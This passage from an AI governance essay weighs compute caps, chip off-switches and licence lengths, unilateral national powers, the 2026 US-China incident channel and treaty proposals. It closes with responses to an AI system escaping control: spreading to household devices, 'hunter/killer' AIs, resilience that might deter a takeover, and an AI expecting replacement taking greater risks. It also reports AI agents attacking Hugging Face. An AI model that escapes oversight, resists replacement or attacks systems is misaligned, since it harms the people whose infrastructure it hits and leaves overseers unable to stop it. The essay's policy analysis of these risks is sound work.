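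Hanson argues that if a regime regulates only the most powerful systems and holds them back, other developers will catch up. If costs fell threefold a year, a cap that costs $1 billion to reach today would cost about $37 million in three years, which thousands of organisations could afford. Aguirre concedes much of this. He expects caps to become harder to maintain as hardware improves, and to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, perhaps even single chips. He values caps partly for the extra time they would give.

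The reply about chips also applies much better to training models than to using them. *The AI power paradox* notes that governments may be able to restrict the materials for building the most advanced models but can do little to stop trained models from spreading, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A published model that can help design a virus is no less dangerous after a better model appears.

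Hanson's argument is strongest against rules that try to keep everyone from getting a given AI ability, and weaker against a power to stop processes that are already doing harm. To use that power, authorities have to reach the computers involved in an incident, but they don't need to license everyone who owns a model, so their workload grows with the number of incidents. Hanson thinks regulation works best when it responds to specific cases of things going wrong, and the July attack was one. But if cheap AI made such attacks common, authorities would need far more staff and much wider cooperation even to use this narrower power.

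### Off-switches in chips

Engineers could extend a regulator's reach by building controls, such as an off-switch, into chips. Export controls mostly limit who may acquire a chip, but an off-switch would let someone stop it after the sale, even in another country.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each AI chip. The blocks would stop the chip from working without a valid, digitally signed licence. Each request for a licence would include a new random number, so the owner couldn't reuse an old licence. Having so many independent blocks is meant to defeat even an attacker who can physically tamper with the chip.

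Aguirre describes other hardware controls. For example, a chip could be designed to work only in approved places, or to produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power used to train a model, so that an inspector wouldn't have to rely on the developer's word.

Refusing to renew a chip's licence stops the chip only when the current licence expires, so the length of the licence matters a great deal. With a one-day licence, a fast-growing process could multiply many times before the chip stops. A one-hour licence would prevent most of that growth, but a fault at the licensing office could then halt every chip within an hour, including those that hospitals depend on. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers for AI to disconnect systems by default if the breaker itself fails, which is safer during a runaway process but worse during an ordinary software fault.

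Nobody has shown that such a switch would withstand a determined state. Aguirre argues that current chips already have the features needed for a first version, and that similar security has worked well in phones. But phone security mainly has to stop thieves, while an AI chip might have to resist a government that owns thousands of the chips and can spend years taking them apart. Whoever held the signing keys could also shut down a rival's economy, and anyone who stole them could issue false licences.

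Older chips would lack the switch, but if every new chip had one and the world's stock doubled each year, they would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But they could still run published models, and so could chips from any country that refused to install the switch.

### What one country can do alone

The United States can reach further than anyone else because it has authority over many of the leading developers, cloud companies and chip designers. Its June order to Anthropic affected customers worldwide. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

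Using this power encourages other countries to make their own chips, which would let them ignore an American off-switch. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, though he had an interest in saying so.

A country without a leading developer can still act inside its borders. It can order banks to freeze payments and local cloud companies to close accounts. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also provide for technical measures against foreign services that break them. Blocking works reasonably well against a public chatbot, but much less well against agents breaking into a hospital from foreign servers, because they may switch to another route. The hospital can try to keep them out, but only someone abroad can turn off the servers.

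### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The main difference is that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

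Bessent said in November that the US and China were still setting up the channel, which would let each promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would also create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not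 say what these would be or when negotiations would take place.

The published terms don't require either government to stop an AI system, but the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If hundreds of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and an early message from Washington could explain that a test had gone wrong.

Washington could use a safety channel to warn China about an AI incident only if it knew about the incident itself. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute. China has stricter requirements for companies,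 but divides oversight among several bodies and has no equivalent specialised centre. In July, OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had made it public. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could not have sent a useful warning through the channel before then.

### Could a treaty go further?

Aguirre argues that a national ban on building superintelligence would fail because developers could move. He wants the United States and China each to conclude that building it would be too dangerous, and then to lead an agreement with strong verification. International bodies might also review developers' evidence that their systems are safe.

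Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a stricter treaty in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's starting cap, and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost less than $1 million, so inspectors would have to supervise many universities and medium-sized companies from the start, which is the expansion Hanson warns about. The researchers accept this because they believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that a higher limit might leave too little margin as training methods improve.

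*The AI power paradox* argues that AI governance can have no gaps, since one dangerous model anywhere could do enormous harm. That standard is reasonable for AI that could end civilisation, but applying it to every harmful agent would rule out agreements that could prevent a lot of damage. For example, the United States and China could promise to halt within hours any process on their territory that the other showed was attacking it. Even this would be difficult, because the victim might have to reveal secret intelligence, and either government could invent an attack to interrupt a rival's project.

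### When a stop cannot reach every copy

Gruetzemacher's plans for responding to a catastrophic loss of control begin with what an AI system needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He divides the responses into three classes. The mildest affect no more than about one data centre. The intermediate ones include shutting down cloud regions or parts of the internet. The most extreme involve widespread shutdowns of electricity and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

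The middle class assumes that the authorities can reach the infrastructure the AI depends on, but a sophisticated system might have spread to household devices by then. He discusses a proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for and destroy the remaining copies. It would probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting, so a mistake in its design could create a second emergency.

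He considers resilience more achievable. One form makes it harder for an AI system to gain a position from which nobody could remove it. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and autonomous machines could require cryptographic authorisation in their hardware. The other form reduces the harm from a shutdown through food and medicine reserves and backup electricity. If such preparation cut the cost of a shutdown from $100 billion to $20 billion, officials could justify a shutdown to avert a $1 trillion loss once the chance of that loss exceeded 2% rather than 10%.

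Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because success would be less certain. This is speculative, and he acknowledges that a system expecting its own replacement might take greater risks. His framework is conceptual and leaves out how anyone would detect or confirm the loss of control.

The practical measures don't depend on the deterrence argument. A physical control at a power station works against an AI system no matter who runs it, so the station's operator doesn't have to find every copy of a published model. But someone would have to install and maintain such controls at thousands of sites, many of them privately owned, and pay for them before anything had gone wrong.
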